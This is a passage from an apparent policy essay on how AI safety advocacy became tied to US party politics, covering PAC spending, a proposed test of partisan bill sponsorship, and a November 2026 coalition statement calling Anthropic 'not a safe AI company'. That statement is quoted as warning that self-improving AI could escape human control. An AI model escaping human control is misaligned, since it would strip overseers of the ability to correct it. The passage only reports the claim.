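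But Republicans can tell when someone has changed only their vocabulary. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, a May 2025 post in his newsletter *Threading the Needle*, Leicht warned that obvious opportunism can hurt AI policy's standing with both parties. Hiring people who were conservatives before they cared about AI avoids much of this problem. Good Ventures' decision in October 2025 to consider more right-of-center AI work should make such hiring easier.

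### Does the accusation make itself true?

The accusation could be self-fulfilling. Officials who believe that AI safety is a Democratic project refuse to hire its advocates or listen to them. The advocates spend more time with Democrats, who do listen, and critics then cite those relationships as proof.

Some recent events fit this account. In October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that the group Tomorrow Together was spending $2.5 million on advertisements against Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. After the election, the group started a campaign to shape AI policy before 2028, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Another group, Guardrails Action, threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to candidates who refused to commit to safety rules,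 as Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. A Republican facing such a campaign could easily conclude that AI safety is a means of attacking his party.

However, Tomorrow Together is a Democratic group that took up AI, so its advertisements don't show that AI safety advocates changed sides. Several established funders instead spent more on the right after David Sacks and others made the accusation. The Future of Life Institute gave money to the Institute for Family Studies, and Public First started a $15 million project to reach conservatives. Hostility from the right seems to have been a reason for this spending.

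If Republicans abandon AI safety, the reason may not be that advocates turned away from them first. In Utah, Republican legislators dropped a safety bill because the White House opposed it. Researchers would need to follow the same people and organizations over time to tell whether Republicans were responding to the advocates or to pressure from their own party.

| What to check | If exclusion pushed advocates toward Democrats | If it did not |
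|---|---|---|
| Safety groups' requests for meetings | They ask fewer Republicans after officials turn them away | They keep asking, whether or not Republicans agree |
| Individual donors | People who used to give to both parties stop giving to Republicans | They gave only to Democrats all along |
| Hiring | Groups hire fewer Republicans than before | The balance stays the same or moves to the right |
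| Sponsors of state bills | Groups stop looking for Republican sponsors | Republicans withdraw under pressure from their own party |

Researchers could start with state bills. German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counts nine transparency bills, of which Democrats proposed four, Republicans four, and members of both parties one. Suppose that next year legislators introduce 25 single-party bills, and only five come from Republicans. If each party were still equally likely to propose a bill, the chance of five or fewer Republican bills would be about 1 in 500. Researchers would have to adjust for the number of legislators each party has. The result would show only that the issue had become partisan, and to learn why, researchers would need advocacy groups' records of whom they approached.

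### The MisAnthropic Statement

*Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises advocates to keep any group from becoming the symbolic "owner" of AI safety. Anthropic has come close to being that owner, and in November 2026 much of the movement publicly disowned the company.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organized the statement and released it on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's stock market listing. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the listing raised more than $81 billion and that the statement had over 1,000 signatories within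 a week.

The signatories include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the heads of ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaign to restrict AI development. Joe Allen and Miller signed from the right, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben from the left. Émile P. Torres, a critic of effective altruism, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, as saying, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything."

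So many established safety groups signed the statement that it is hard to maintain that the movement works for Anthropic. But the statement supports part of what Sacks said about the company, because "self-serving regulation" is close to his charge of regulatory capture, though Sacks blamed Anthropic for too many state AI laws, while the Center for AI Safety says it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement as a response to the listing and to Anthropic's "safety" branding. It doesn't mention political parties, so it is weak evidence that the signatories were trying to escape a partisan label.

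Hendrycks also said that some supporters were afraid to sign. Nobody can check how many, and he benefits from the suggestion that support is wider than the list shows. Still, the fear is plausible. Anthropic employs many of the field's researchers, and its founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, so a nonprofit that denounces the company may be offending a future donor. Of the roughly 90 signatories displayed on the statement's website, none lists a position at Public First, which has received $40 million from Anthropic, or at ARI, which has the same leader, though people at those groups may simply disagree with the statement.
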